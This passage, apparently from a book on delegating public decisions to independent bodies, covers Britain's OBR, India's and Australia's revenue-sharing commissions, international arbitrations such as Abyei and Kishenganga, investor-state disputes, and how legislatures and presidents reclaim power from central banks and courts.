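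On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under the new prime minister, Liz Truss, announced £45 billion of tax cuts, the largest package in half a century. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal council, had offered to update its forecast, but Kwarteng had not asked it to. Three days later the pound reached a record low against the dollar. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% within days, and on 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the market from collapsing.

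Kwarteng planned to publish a forecast in late November, then brought the date forward to 31 October to calm investors. Truss dismissed him on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

Lenders were also reacting to a large, unfunded tax cut at a time of high inflation and rising interest rates worldwide, so the episode does not prove that they punish a government for ignoring its fiscal council. Many pension funds had invested with borrowed money and had to sell bonds quickly as prices fell. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank of England, attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to these forced sales. A published forecast would probably have shown that the tax cuts were unaffordable, and might have frightened investors just as much. The episode does suggest that investors treat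 a missing forecast as bad news, and Kwarteng's decision to hurry the next one shows that he thought so too.

Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before a government announces permanent measures worth at least 1% of GDP, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast. If it doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Emergency measures are exempt. Ministers can still adopt a policy that the OBR considers unaffordable, but it is now much harder for them to do so without a published assessment.

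### The early release of November 2025

A body that exerts influence by publishing also needs to control when it publishes. On 26 November 2025, almost an hour before Reeves began her Budget speech, outsiders opened the OBR's full forecast, which contained the measures she was about to announce. The web address followed the pattern of earlier reports, so journalists could guess it (BBC, 2025). The OBR's investigators found no hostile cyber activity and called the release the worst failure in the organisation's 15-year history.

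The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December, the day the investigators reported. MPs had approved him for a second five-year term only that July. He said he was leaving so the OBR could move on from the incident, but relations with the Treasury were already tense. On 28 November, he had sent MPs the dates and results of the forecasts Reeves had received before the Budget. Reeves had been warning the public about weak productivity, but the forecast of 31 October showed her meeting her main rule by £4.2 billion before any new measures. Opponents accused her of misleading the public, which she denied.

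The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a later report by the government's cyber security agency, raised the number of early downloads from 43 to at least 24,701. The UK government's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) adds that the wider access came after the media had begun reporting the contents. Outsiders had also opened the March 2025 forecast early. In June 2026, the OBR described new publishing arrangements that use the government's website.

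The post of chair stayed vacant for more than seven months. Reeves chose Jonathan Haskel, an economist and former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, and MPs on the Treasury Committee approved him in July 2026. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes their complaint that the Treasury had taken its time and then expected them to hurry. Haskel was in office for the October Budget. The OBR had lost its previous chair over the error, but it kept its role, and nobody had found fault with the forecast itself.

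### India's formula for sharing taxes

Fiscal councils judge whether a budget is sound, whereas revenue-sharing commissions propose who should get the money. India's central government collects most of the major taxes, while the states pay for much of the country's schooling, health care and policing. The constitution therefore requires a new Finance Commission every five years, which recommends what share of central taxes the states should receive and how to divide it among them.

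The Sixteenth Finance Commission's award runs from April 2026 to March 2031. It keeps the states' share at 41% of a common pool and divides that sum among them using six criteria. The table gives the weights from PRS Legislative Research's *16th FC Report Summary* and applies them to an invented state that is fairly large and poor.

| Criterion | Weight, 2021–26 | Weight, 2026–31 | Invented state's share of the national total | Percentage points it earns, 2026–31 |
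|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income distance | 45% | 42.5% | 16% | 6.80 |
| Population in 2011 | 15% | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 |
| Demographic performance | 12.5% | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
| Area | 15% | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Forest | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Contribution to GDP | – | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Tax and fiscal effort | 2.5% | – | 8% | – |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 11.45 |

Income distance is the gap between a state's income per person and the average of the three richest large states, multiplied by the state's population, and it favours poor states. Demographic performance rewards states for slowing their population growth, since they would otherwise lose money for having fewer people. The invented state gets 11.45% of the states' share of the pool, or about 4.7 rupees of every 100 in the pool. Under the old weights it would have received 11.73%, so the new formula cuts its transfer by a little over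 2%.

Most of the controversy is about the new reward for contributing to GDP. Policy Circle's *16th Finance Commission* explains that the formula uses the square root of each state's share of the economy, so a state that produces 16% of GDP scores twice, not four times, as much as one that produces 4%. EY's *GoI-state fiscal transfers* finds that this criterion still reduces the shares of the large poorer states and of several in the hills and the north-east. Overall, *Performance over Privilege*, an article in the journal of India's chartered accountants, counts 14 states that gained and 14 that lost.

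A formula makes the division predictable and lets others check it, but it can't show that 10% is the right weight for economic output. The right weight depends on how far a tax system should help poor states and how far it should reward productive ones. The constitution doesn't specify this, so each Indian commission has to decide what "fair" means, whereas the official in the cake model had been told.

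The central government also controls the size of the pool, which excludes special levies known as cesses and surcharges. In 2025–26 the pool was about 81% of gross central tax revenue, so the states' 41% came to roughly a third of all central taxes. If the government raises money through a cess instead of an ordinary tax, it can keep all of it without breaking the formula.

### Khemani's comparison

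For decades India also shared out money through the Planning Commission, which the cabinet created in 1950 and the prime minister chaired. Srinivasan and Wallack (2022) point out that it could allocate funds for specific purposes and monitor how states used them, even in policy areas that the constitution gave to the states. Because two bodies paid the same states in the same years, researchers could compare an independent allocator with a political one.

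Stuti Khemani's 2003 World Bank working paper, *Partisan politics and intergovernmental transfers in India*, compared transfers to states from 1972 to 1995. It found that transfers under political control usually favoured states governed by the national ruling party, and helped that party win seats in the national parliament. The Finance Commission's transfers favoured states governed by other parties.

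Arulampalam, Dasgupta and colleagues (2008), in *Electoral Goals and Center-State Transfers*, suggest that the favouritism arises because voters can't easily tell which government paid for a new road. If the national ruling party sends money to a state run by its opponents, they get part of the credit. It does best to spend in states that it also governs and where many voters are undecided. Among 14 states between 1974 and 1997, those that met both conditions received an estimated 16% more in discretionary transfers than states that met neither.

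Khemani concluded that constitutional rules restrain partisan politics. The contrast between the two bodies is good evidence for this, because anything that made a state generally more deserving should have raised both kinds of transfer. The Finance Commission's result is odd, though, since a neutral body should have favoured neither side. Its members may have been compensating for the other grants, or the states that voted for opposition parties may have scored higher on its criteria. The two bodies also paid for different things, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

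India's government abolished the Planning Commission after 2014, but the Finance Commission has survived large changes in the country's politics. Rai and Vaishnav (2023) found in *The Rise and Resilience of Fiscal Transfers Amidst Party System Change* that transfers to the states held up even after one party came to dominate national politics.

### Australia's change of method

Australia's Commonwealth Grants Commission, founded in 1933, advises on how to divide the revenue from a national sales tax. It has traditionally aimed to let every state provide services of the same standard if it made the same effort to raise its own taxes. The commission estimates what each state could raise and what its services would cost, given factors like remoteness and the age of its population. It then recommends a "relativity" for each state, where 1 means the national average per person. If that average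 were A$3,000, a state with a relativity of 0.3 would get about A$900 per resident.

Western Australia's relativity fell to 0.3 in 2015–16. A mining boom had made the state rich, and the commission's method redistributed most of the gain to other states. The method also lagged by several years, so Western Australia's share was lowest when iron ore prices had already fallen. The state's politicians complained that the system punished success, and Western Australia had several marginal seats in the federal parliament.

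In 2018, the federal parliament changed the method with the support of both main parties. The commission had previously raised every state to the level of the strongest, which was Western Australia. The new standard is the stronger of New South Wales and Victoria. Parliament also set a minimum relativity of 0.7 from 2022, rising to 0.75 from 2024, which would be A$2,250 per resident in the example above. To win the other states' agreement, the federal government promised to compensate any that lost money, at a cost of several billion dollars a year. It later extended this guarantee to 2030.

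Critics regard the change as a gift to the country's richest state. Defenders can point out that the Productivity Commission, another independent advisory body, had also recommended less than full equalisation, though it suggested a different standard. Elected politicians openly redefined a fair division, and the Grants Commission kept calculating under the new definition. Under Tucker's principles, that choice would remain with politicians even if they made it badly.

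### Who signs

Both commissions come closer to pure allocation than any central bank or court, yet neither can pay out money on its own authority. In Australia, the federal treasurer determines the relativities after receiving the commission's advice and consulting the states. In India, the government must tell parliament what it has done about each recommendation. The government accepted the recommended tax shares for 2026–31, as it normally does, but it rejected two of the five categories of grants that the previous commission recommended.

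Governments rarely change the recommended tax shares, because any state that lost from a change could point to the commission's figure and ask what justified the difference. The commissions' advice is therefore close to binding in ordinary years. The government's formal acceptance still matters, because it makes elected politicians, whom voters can remove, responsible for the result. The danger is that acceptance becomes automatic and no elected politician ever considers whether economic output should have a 10% weight or none.

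## Arbitration panels and the consent of the parties

India's Finance Commission depends on a government to adopt its figures. Two countries that disagree about a river have no government above them, and neither would accept a ruling from the other's courts, but they can agree beforehand to be bound by a third party's decision. An arbitration panel's power comes only from such an agreement, so its record shows fairly clearly how much consent can achieve.

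### How an arbitration works

The agreement to arbitrate may cover a single dispute or all future disputes under a contract or treaty. It sets the question, the applicable law and how the panel is chosen. Usually each side appoints an equal number of members, and the chair is neutral. The panel reads written arguments, holds a hearing and issues a reasoned award, which normally cannot be appealed.

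The ICSID Convention of 1965, which created the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors, lets the losing side seek annulment of an award on five grounds: the panel was improperly constituted, it manifestly exceeded its powers (for example, by deciding a matter that nobody had submitted), a member was corrupt, the panel seriously broke a basic rule of procedure, or it failed to give reasons. A mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for annulment. If it were, most losers would reargue the whole case, and a promise to accept the award would have little effect.

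An arbitration award is easier to enforce when the loser has to pay money than when it has to do something else. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign commercial awards under the New York Convention of 1958, and ICSID's members must treat an award of money like a final judgment of their own courts. In 2018 an American judge let Crystallex, a Canadian mining company to which Venezuela owed $1.2 billion, seize shares in the parent company of Citgo, Venezuela's oil refiner in the United States. But no court can make a state move a border or open a sluice gate. The winner in such a case has to rely on diplomatic pressure and on the loser's wish to be trusted in later agreements.

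The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, founded in 1899, handled the boundary and river cases below. Despite its name, it has no permanent judges and mostly provides staff and hearing rooms for panels that the parties set up. In June 2026 it was administering seven arbitrations between states, 90 between investors and states, and 101 over contracts involving a public body, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

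### Abyei

Abyei lies on the border between Sudan and what is now South Sudan. The 2005 peace agreement that ended Sudan's civil war promised Abyei's residents a vote on whether to belong to the north or the south, but someone first had to establish the area's boundaries. The agreement defined Abyei as the area of nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms that colonial officials had transferred to the northern province of Kordofan in 1905, but no map from that year showed its eastern or western limits.

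A commission of experts drew Abyei's boundary in 2005. Its report was supposed to be final, but Sudan's government refused to accept it, according to the Enough Project, an advocacy group. In May 2008 fighting destroyed much of Abyei town. Two months later the government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, a non-state armed movement from the south, agreed to arbitrate. Each side named two arbitrators. The Permanent Court's secretary-general appointed the chair, and the panel had 90 days after the hearings to decide, according to *Abyei Arbitration*, a review from the American Society of International Law.

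The parties asked the panel to decide whether the experts had exceeded their mandate. If they had, the panel was to draw the boundary itself; otherwise, it was to order both sides to carry out the experts' report. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary, *Abyei Arbitration* (2009), the panel concluded that it could redraw the line only after finding that the experts had exceeded their mandate. It therefore had to begin by asking only whether they had understood their task reasonably and explained their conclusions, rather than whether their line was correct.

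The 1905 formula could mean either the land where the Ngok Dinka lived or the land that officials had moved from one province to another. Sudan's government preferred the second reading, which would have reduced Abyei to a narrow strip without oil fields. The experts had chosen the first. The panel found their choice reasonable and declined to say which reading was better.

The panel was less satisfied with the experts' reasons. Their written terms apparently didn't explicitly require any, but the panel inferred a duty to give them from what both sides had expected of a scientific report in a peace process. The experts had properly explained the northern limit of permanent Ngok settlement, so the panel upheld that line. Further north, the Ngok shared land with the Misseriya, nomads who bring their cattle there to graze. The experts had set the limit of this shared land using evidence they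 themselves called inconclusive. They had done the same for the eastern line, and they had given no reasons for the western one.

The panel therefore replaced those lines. It relied mainly on a former district commissioner and an anthropologist who had lived in a Misseriya camp for more than two years. Both sides had also cited them. The panel moved the eastern boundary almost 60 kilometres west. Abyei shrank from about 18,500 to 10,500 square kilometres, and the Heglig oil field was left outside it. The panel added that the new boundary didn't extinguish anyone's traditional grazing rights.

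Both sides accepted the award in July 2009, but the vote due in January 2011 never took place because they could not agree on whether the Misseriya counted as residents, an issue neither side had asked the panel to decide. In May 2011, Sudan's army seized Abyei town and about 100,000 people fled. United Nations peacekeepers arrived that summer. South Sudan, independent since July 2011, occupied Heglig for several days in 2012. It argued that the ruling had placed the oil field outside Abyei but not in Sudan, which was correct given the wording of the question put to the panel.

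The Security Council voted on 13 November 2026 to keep the peacekeepers in Abyei until November 2027. Alwihda Info's *Abyei* (2026) reports that the United States toughened the demands on both governments and that China abstained. *Sudanese Groups Protest Abyei Election Plan* (Ncube, 2026) reports that three days after the vote, groups from northern Abyei petitioned the UN against South Sudan's plan to hold elections in the area, now set for February 2027.

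Most of this is not the arbitrators' fault. They answered a hard question on time, and the parties then failed to settle the questions they had kept for themselves. But a narrow question is easier to agree on partly because it leaves out what the parties most disagree about.

### A minimum flow for the Kishenganga

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones. India may generate hydroelectric power on the western rivers within strict limits. In 2010, Pakistan challenged India's 330-megawatt Kishenganga project, which would send water through tunnels into another tributary and leave less for a plant that Pakistan was building downstream.

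A seven-member panel decided in February 2013 that India could divert the water but had to leave some in the river, though the treaty didn't say how much. Pakistan wanted at least 18 cubic metres per second (The News, *Win win decision*), while India's highest figure was 4.25 (Dawn, *India told to ensure water flow for Neelum Jhelum project*).

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Court of Arbitration Renders its Final Award* (2013) explains how the panel set the river's minimum flow. The panel first considered the river's ecology, which taken alone suggested 12 cumecs. But India had committed to its project before Pakistan committed to its own, and the panel had already ruled that this gave India priority. It concluded that India should have at least half the average flow in the driest months. A minimum of 9 cumecs met that condition, and would also preserve the river's natural flow from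 December to February even in the driest winter of a 34-year record. India would lose about 5.7% of the plant's annual output.

The panel calculated that 9 cumecs would leave India 51.9% of the water in January, which implies an average January flow of about 18.7 cumecs. The table uses that average for the other figures.

| Minimum flow | Where the figure comes from | India's share at the average January flow |
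|---|---|---|
| 4.25 cumecs | India's highest proposal | 77% |
| 9 cumecs | The award | 52% |
| 12 cumecs | The panel's figure for the environment alone | 36% |
| 18 cumecs | Pakistan's request | 4% |

The panel based its figure partly on hydrology and partly on its own judgement of what was fair. It didn't simply split the difference, as arbitrators are often accused of doing; that would have given about 11 cumecs. The treaty has no rule that the state which builds first should have half of a dry month's water, so the arbitrators had to decide that themselves. They could do so without much controversy because both governments had asked for a figure and the amount at stake was modest.

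They also recognised that they might be wrong, so they allowed either country to request a review of the minimum seven years after the first diversion. The plant opened in 2018, so either could first do so in 2025, the year India stopped applying the treaty.

### India's refusal

Under the treaty, a neutral expert, who is an engineer, settles certain technical questions, and a court of arbitration decides wider disputes. In 2016, Pakistan asked for a court to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a larger Indian plant, Ratle, and India asked for a neutral expert on largely the same points. The World Bank delayed both requests for six years, then let both go ahead. India objected that the two proceedings couldn't lawfully run in parallel. It has stayed away from the court and appointed nobody to it, leaving it with five members instead of seven.

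On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up supporting cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any part in the attack. The court of arbitration hearing a case under the treaty asked both governments how this affected the case, and only Pakistan replied. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) reports the court's unanimous ruling that the treaty continues until both states agree to end it, and that one party can't stop a case that has already begun.

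In August 2025 the court ruled on the treaty's general meaning. It held that India must "let flow" the western rivers, that the exceptions for hydroelectric plants are narrow, and that India must show that its designs comply. In May 2026 the court explained in a further award how to calculate the water that a plant may store temporarily. Under that award, India can't justify a larger reservoir by assuming turbines or a pattern of demand that don't match how it will run the plant.

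A party's absence threatens the fairness of a hearing. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025) describes how, in India's absence, the judges pieced together its views from old correspondence and earlier cases, made Pakistan produce historical records, and questioned Pakistan's lawyers on weak points. This is probably the best that a panel can do, but it isn't the same as hearing India's engineers defend their designs.

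On 31 August 2026 the court held that India had no justification for suspending or ending the treaty. The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reports that India may not raise Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the designs, which should happen by July 2027. India rejected the award the same day and said the ruling would not affect its projects. India repeated this in September, after Pakistan circulated a letter about the ruling to the Security Council. Experts quoted in Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) thought the award might carry diplomatic weight and win Pakistan sympathy abroad, even without a means of enforcement.

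India objects to the court's existence as well as its award. Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court’s supplemental award in Indus Waters case* quotes India's foreign ministry as calling the creation of the court a serious breach of the treaty. The treaty lets a court of arbitration decide whether it has jurisdiction, but India denies that this body is such a court, and the body has ruled that it is. Someone has to make the final decision. If each state could decide for itself whether a panel was properly formed, compulsory arbitration would be voluntary in practice. But a panel that judges its own authority has the same advantage as a constitutional court that interprets its own powers. People mostly obey constitutional courts, whereas India can disregard this panel's rulings because it controls the dams.

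### Investors against states

Most arbitrations against states concern foreign investors. In an investment treaty, a state promises to treat investors from the other country fairly and to compensate them if it seizes their property. It also makes a standing offer to arbitrate with any of them. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, so the state consented years earlier to a dispute it couldn't foresee, with a company it may never have heard of. States generally can't start a case.

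UN Trade and Development, the UN's trade agency, had counted more than 1,300 known investor-state arbitration cases by the end of 2023. States had won just under two fifths of the concluded cases and investors just over a quarter. About a fifth had settled, usually on secret terms. Defenders of the system cite these figures as proof that it doesn't favour companies, but many of the states' wins were rulings that the panel had no jurisdiction. Among cases decided on the merits, investors had won about 60% in an earlier count by the agency. Neither result is strong evidence for or against bias, because we don't know how many of the claims deserved to succeed.

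ICSID reported in 2016 that committees had annulled only about 5% of its awards, in whole or in part. Committees can't annul an award for an error of law, even a serious one. In 2005 a panel ordered Argentina to pay CMS, an American gas company, $133 million for measures taken during the country's financial crisis, and rejected Argentina's defence that the crisis had left it no choice. Two years later an annulment committee found serious legal errors in the panel's treatment of that defence, but let the payment stand. By then another panel had accepted a similar defence for part of the same crisis. ICSID committees can't resolve such conflicts the way an appeal court could.

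Critics also say that arbitrators favour whoever appoints them. In 2011 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment decisions and found 34 dissents by party-appointed arbitrators, almost all in favour of the side that had appointed the dissenter. Jan Paulsson, who sat on the Kishenganga panel, argued in 2010 that parties should stop choosing their own arbitrators.

Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg replied in 2013 that a party naturally picks someone whose known views suit its case, so the dissenter may be sincere. Most of van den Berg's cases also had no dissent, so many appointees had voted against the side that chose them. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tried to separate the two explanations with an experiment. They gave arbitration professionals an imaginary case and varied at random who had appointed them. Participants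 were more inclined to award legal costs to the party that had appointed them, even though random assignment had ruled out any prior sympathy. The experiment measured a decision about costs, not about who should win, but it makes it hard to believe that selection is the whole explanation.

A neutral chair limits the influence of partisan members, who roughly cancel each other out, but does not correct a bias that all three members share. Arbitrators earn fees by the case and only investors can bring cases, so critics suspect the whole profession of interpreting treaties in investors' favor. Arbitrators reply that states also appoint members, and that nobody is appointed chair without a reputation for fairness. To address the criticism, the European Union's trade agreement with Canada provides for a standing tribunal whose members are assigned to cases at random. This removes the suspicion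 about appointments, but it also prevents the parties from choosing their arbitrators, which was much of the reason they trusted arbitration.

### Leaving, and staying bound

Some states have concluded that agreeing to arbitration was a mistake. Bolivia left the ICSID Convention in 2007, Ecuador in 2010, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. When Honduras left, it was facing a claim of almost $11 billion from the developers of Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone whose legal basis the Honduran congress had repealed. Ecuador rejoined in 2021 under a government that wanted foreign investment.

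A state's withdrawal from ICSID takes effect six months after notice, but it doesn't cancel consent the state has already given. ConocoPhillips sued Venezuela in 2007 over seized oil projects and won $8.7 billion in 2019, nearly seven years after Venezuela left. A country's investment treaties also stay in force after it leaves ICSID, and many of them let investors use another forum.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, goes further and continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left at the start of 2016 and soon afterwards refused a permit for an offshore oil field. The British company Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017, and in 2022 a panel awarded it about €190 million. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because one of the arbitrators hadn't disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. Italy has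 therefore avoided the payment, at least for the time being, but leaving the treaty didn't protect it from the claim.

France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the European Union were among those that left between 2023 and 2025, mostly because they thought the treaty protected fossil fuels from climate policy. The EU and all its members except Hungary have declared that the 20-year clause doesn't apply among themselves. Investors from elsewhere, such as Japan, can still rely on it into the 2040s.

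The commitment argument justifies some survival clause of this kind, and perhaps a long one for investors who relied on the promise. But 20 years spans four or five elections, and voters who change their minds about coal in that time cannot reduce the cost of acting on it. By Majone's standard, that an override should be neither too easy nor too difficult, ICSID's six-month period looks defensible and the Energy Charter's clause looks too strict.

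### What consent adds

Unlike a central banker or a judge, an arbitrator has the losing party's advance agreement to the particular procedure. A party that helped write the question and choose the panel can complain that the award is mistaken, but will find it hard to deny the panel's right to make it. The agreement also limits the panel's remit more tightly than most statutes would. The Abyei panel, for example, had a two-part question and a deadline, and it spent much of its award determining what it was not allowed to consider.

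How much a party's consent justifies depends on what the party knew and what alternatives it had. Lauge Poulsen's *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015) shows that many developing countries signed investment treaties without understanding that they might be sued. When a Swiss company brought the first investment treaty claim against Pakistan in 2001, officials could find no record that anyone had negotiated the treaty. Defending a claim is also expensive. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy put a state's average legal costs at about $4.7 million in 2021. Lack of evidence can also hurt a party. In the Kishenganga case, Pakistan couldn't estimate how much water its farmers in the valley would need in future, so the panel left farming out of its calculation.

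Coercion is harder to detect because the weaker side usually signs the agreement. In 1897, Venezuela agreed under American pressure to arbitrate its border with British Guiana. No Venezuelan sat on the panel, which had two British members, two Americans and a Russian chair. In 1899 the panel awarded Britain about nine tenths of the disputed land without explaining why. Venezuela complied for decades, then declared the award void in 1962, after one of its lawyers had alleged a secret deal in a memorandum published after his death. Guyana took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 2018. The allegation may be false, but nobody could check it against the panel's reasons because the panel published none.

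Some of the people with the most at stake in an arbitration are not parties to it. Sudan's government argued in The Hague for a boundary that would have suited the Misseriya, and the southern movement argued for the Ngok Dinka, but each had its own interest in the oil. The panel affirmed the Misseriya herders' grazing rights, but because the herders weren't a party, they could not enforce that part of the award when armed men closed the routes south.

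## How delegated power is taken back

A state that regrets agreeing to arbitration can leave the treaty, although it may still face old claims for years. Politicians who regret empowering a central bank or a court can abolish it, but they also have milder options. They can decline to reappoint its members, remove a member for cause, override a single decision or rewrite the mandate. Each step, up to abolition, takes back more power than the one before, but it isn't always harder to carry out, and some of the milder steps damage a body's independence more than the severe ones do.

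### Who has to agree

The table compares three central banks with the highest courts of Germany and Canada.

| Step | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB | Constitutional court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reappointing | President and Senate, for the chair, every four years | Chancellor, for outside committee members, every three years | Doesn't arise for the executive board, whose members serve one eight-year term | Doesn't arise: German judges serve one term, Canadian judges stay until 75 |
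| Removing for cause | President, after notice and a hearing; courts can review the decision | The Bank's own board, with the chancellor's consent | European Court of Justice, if the ECB asks it to | Germany: the federal president, if two thirds of the court's judges agree. Canada: both houses of parliament |
| Overriding one decision | Congress, by passing a law | Treasury, in extreme circumstances; both houses of Parliament must approve | Nobody, unless a court finds the decision unlawful | Germany: two thirds of both chambers. Canada: a simple majority, for some rights |
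| Rewriting the mandate | Congress | Chancellor for the inflation target, Parliament for the rest | All member states | Those who can amend the constitution |
| Abolishing the body | Congress | Parliament | All member states | Those who can amend the constitution |

The US Congress could override an interest-rate decision, rewrite the Fed's mandate or abolish the Fed by passing an ordinary law. Any such law needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Abolition is harder than the other two only for political reasons.

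It also matters whether delegated power lapses or continues if nobody acts. The charters of the two early American national banks ran out after 20 years, so their supporters had to win a new vote to keep them. President Andrew Jackson ended the Second Bank of the United States by vetoing its renewal in 1832. The Fed's regional banks also began with 20-year charters, but Congress made them permanent in 1927. A president who shared Jackson's views would now have to persuade Congress to pass a law to abolish them.

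Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the British Treasury can issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power. The arrangement is close to the one that works best in Lohmann's model, where overriding the central bank is difficult but possible.

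The ECB is at the other extreme. Even a government that suspects a central banker of a crime may have trouble removing him. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the governor of the national central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office on suspicion of bribery. Because he also sat on the ECB's council, he could appeal to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct.

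The power to decline reappointment can influence members even though nobody is entitled to a second term, because a member who wants one may begin voting to please whoever decides. This is a good reason for long single terms. Requiring a second party to approve the replacement also helps. Donald Trump replaced Jerome Powell as chair of the Fed with Kevin Warsh in 2026. According to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Powell in late 2025 and dropped it the following April, reportedly because at least one Republican senator refused to advance Warsh's nomination until it did.

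### Canada's override clause

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare, by simple majority, that a law applies despite certain Charter rights, including free expression, liberty and equality. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Elections must also be held at least every five years, so voters can object before any renewal. The clause doesn't cover the right to vote, so a government can't use it to stop people from voting it out.

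In 1988, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Quebec couldn't require shop signs to be in French only. Within days, Quebec kept the rule for outdoor signs by using the constitution's notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override some rights for five years at a time. Quebec let the override lapse in 1993 and allowed other languages as long as French was more prominent. In 2022, Ontario used the clause to impose a contract on school support staff and ban them from striking. Unions threatened much wider strikes, and the province repealed the law within two weeks.

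These cases suggest a workable answer to Waldron's complaint that a handful of judges settle disagreements about rights for everyone. Judges give their reasons, and elected politicians may override them, but only openly and for a limited time. The clause works less well when legislators use it before any court has ruled, because it then mainly prevents judges from striking down the law. Quebec did this in 2019, when it banned teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and it renewed the override in 2024.

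### Retrievable, but not too easily

Blinder wrote in 1997 that, in a democracy, "delegated authority must be retrievable." Congress could undo the Fed's independence whenever it chose, but Blinder thought politicians should reverse the central bank's decisions only in extreme circumstances. He was glad that the means existed and that nobody had used them.

Blinder compared Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who had ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, Congress can take back the power it has delegated. Its promise not to do so is therefore effective only to the extent that people believe it.

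The inflation model can show how much that belief matters. With the numbers used earlier, average inflation is 0.4% under the conservative banker and 2% under the government. Suppose people see a 25% chance that politicians will take over before anyone sets policy. Leaving shocks aside, the banker would choose inflation of (πᵉ + 4)/11 and the politicians (πᵉ + 4)/3, where πᵉ is the inflation people expect. Expectations are correct on average only if

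πᵉ = 0.75 × (πᵉ + 4)/11 + 0.25 × (πᵉ + 4)/3

which gives expected inflation of about 0.71%.

The threat of a takeover lowers output even in years when nobody carries it out. If the banker stays in charge, inflation is 0.43%, which is lower than people expected, so output falls about 0.29% below normal. But if people put the chance of a takeover at only 2%, expected inflation is 0.42%. A legislature can therefore keep the power to intervene with almost no loss of output, provided people believe it will hardly ever use it.

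### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court made one way of taking back delegated power much easier to use at most American agencies, but kept the obstacles to using it at the Fed.

Since 1935, a precedent called *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to bar the president from removing members of bodies like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, except for reasons such as neglect of duty. In his second term, Trump dismissed dozens of officials with this kind of protection, including the FTC's Rebecca Slaughter, arguing that the protection was unconstitutional.

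In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court agreed by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues on the government's behalf, all of which the majority counted as executive power. Dozens of other agencies do similar things, and the president can probably now dismiss their members at will.

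Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as democratic. He argued that officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, because voters can then hold officials to account through presidential elections. But Congress had granted these powers on the understanding that presidents wouldn't control how the agencies used them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, accepted that Congress might never have given agencies so much power without that understanding. He added that a president would probably veto any attempt to take the power back, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

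Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the constitution mentions removal only through impeachment. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the new rule.

That exception came from the day's other case. Lisa Cook's term on the Fed's Board of Governors runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025, the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump posted that Cook must resign. Five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and lower courts kept her in office.

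In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office. A 1913 law, which Congress re-enacted in 1935, lets the president remove a governor only "for cause". The majority reasoned that when Congress wrote those words, judges already understood that an official with a fixed term was entitled to notice and a hearing. It said Trump should have explained the evidence, offered Cook a way to respond and set a deadline, all of which he could have done in writing without meeting her. The majority also ruled that judges can review a president's reasons and keep a governor in office while they do so.

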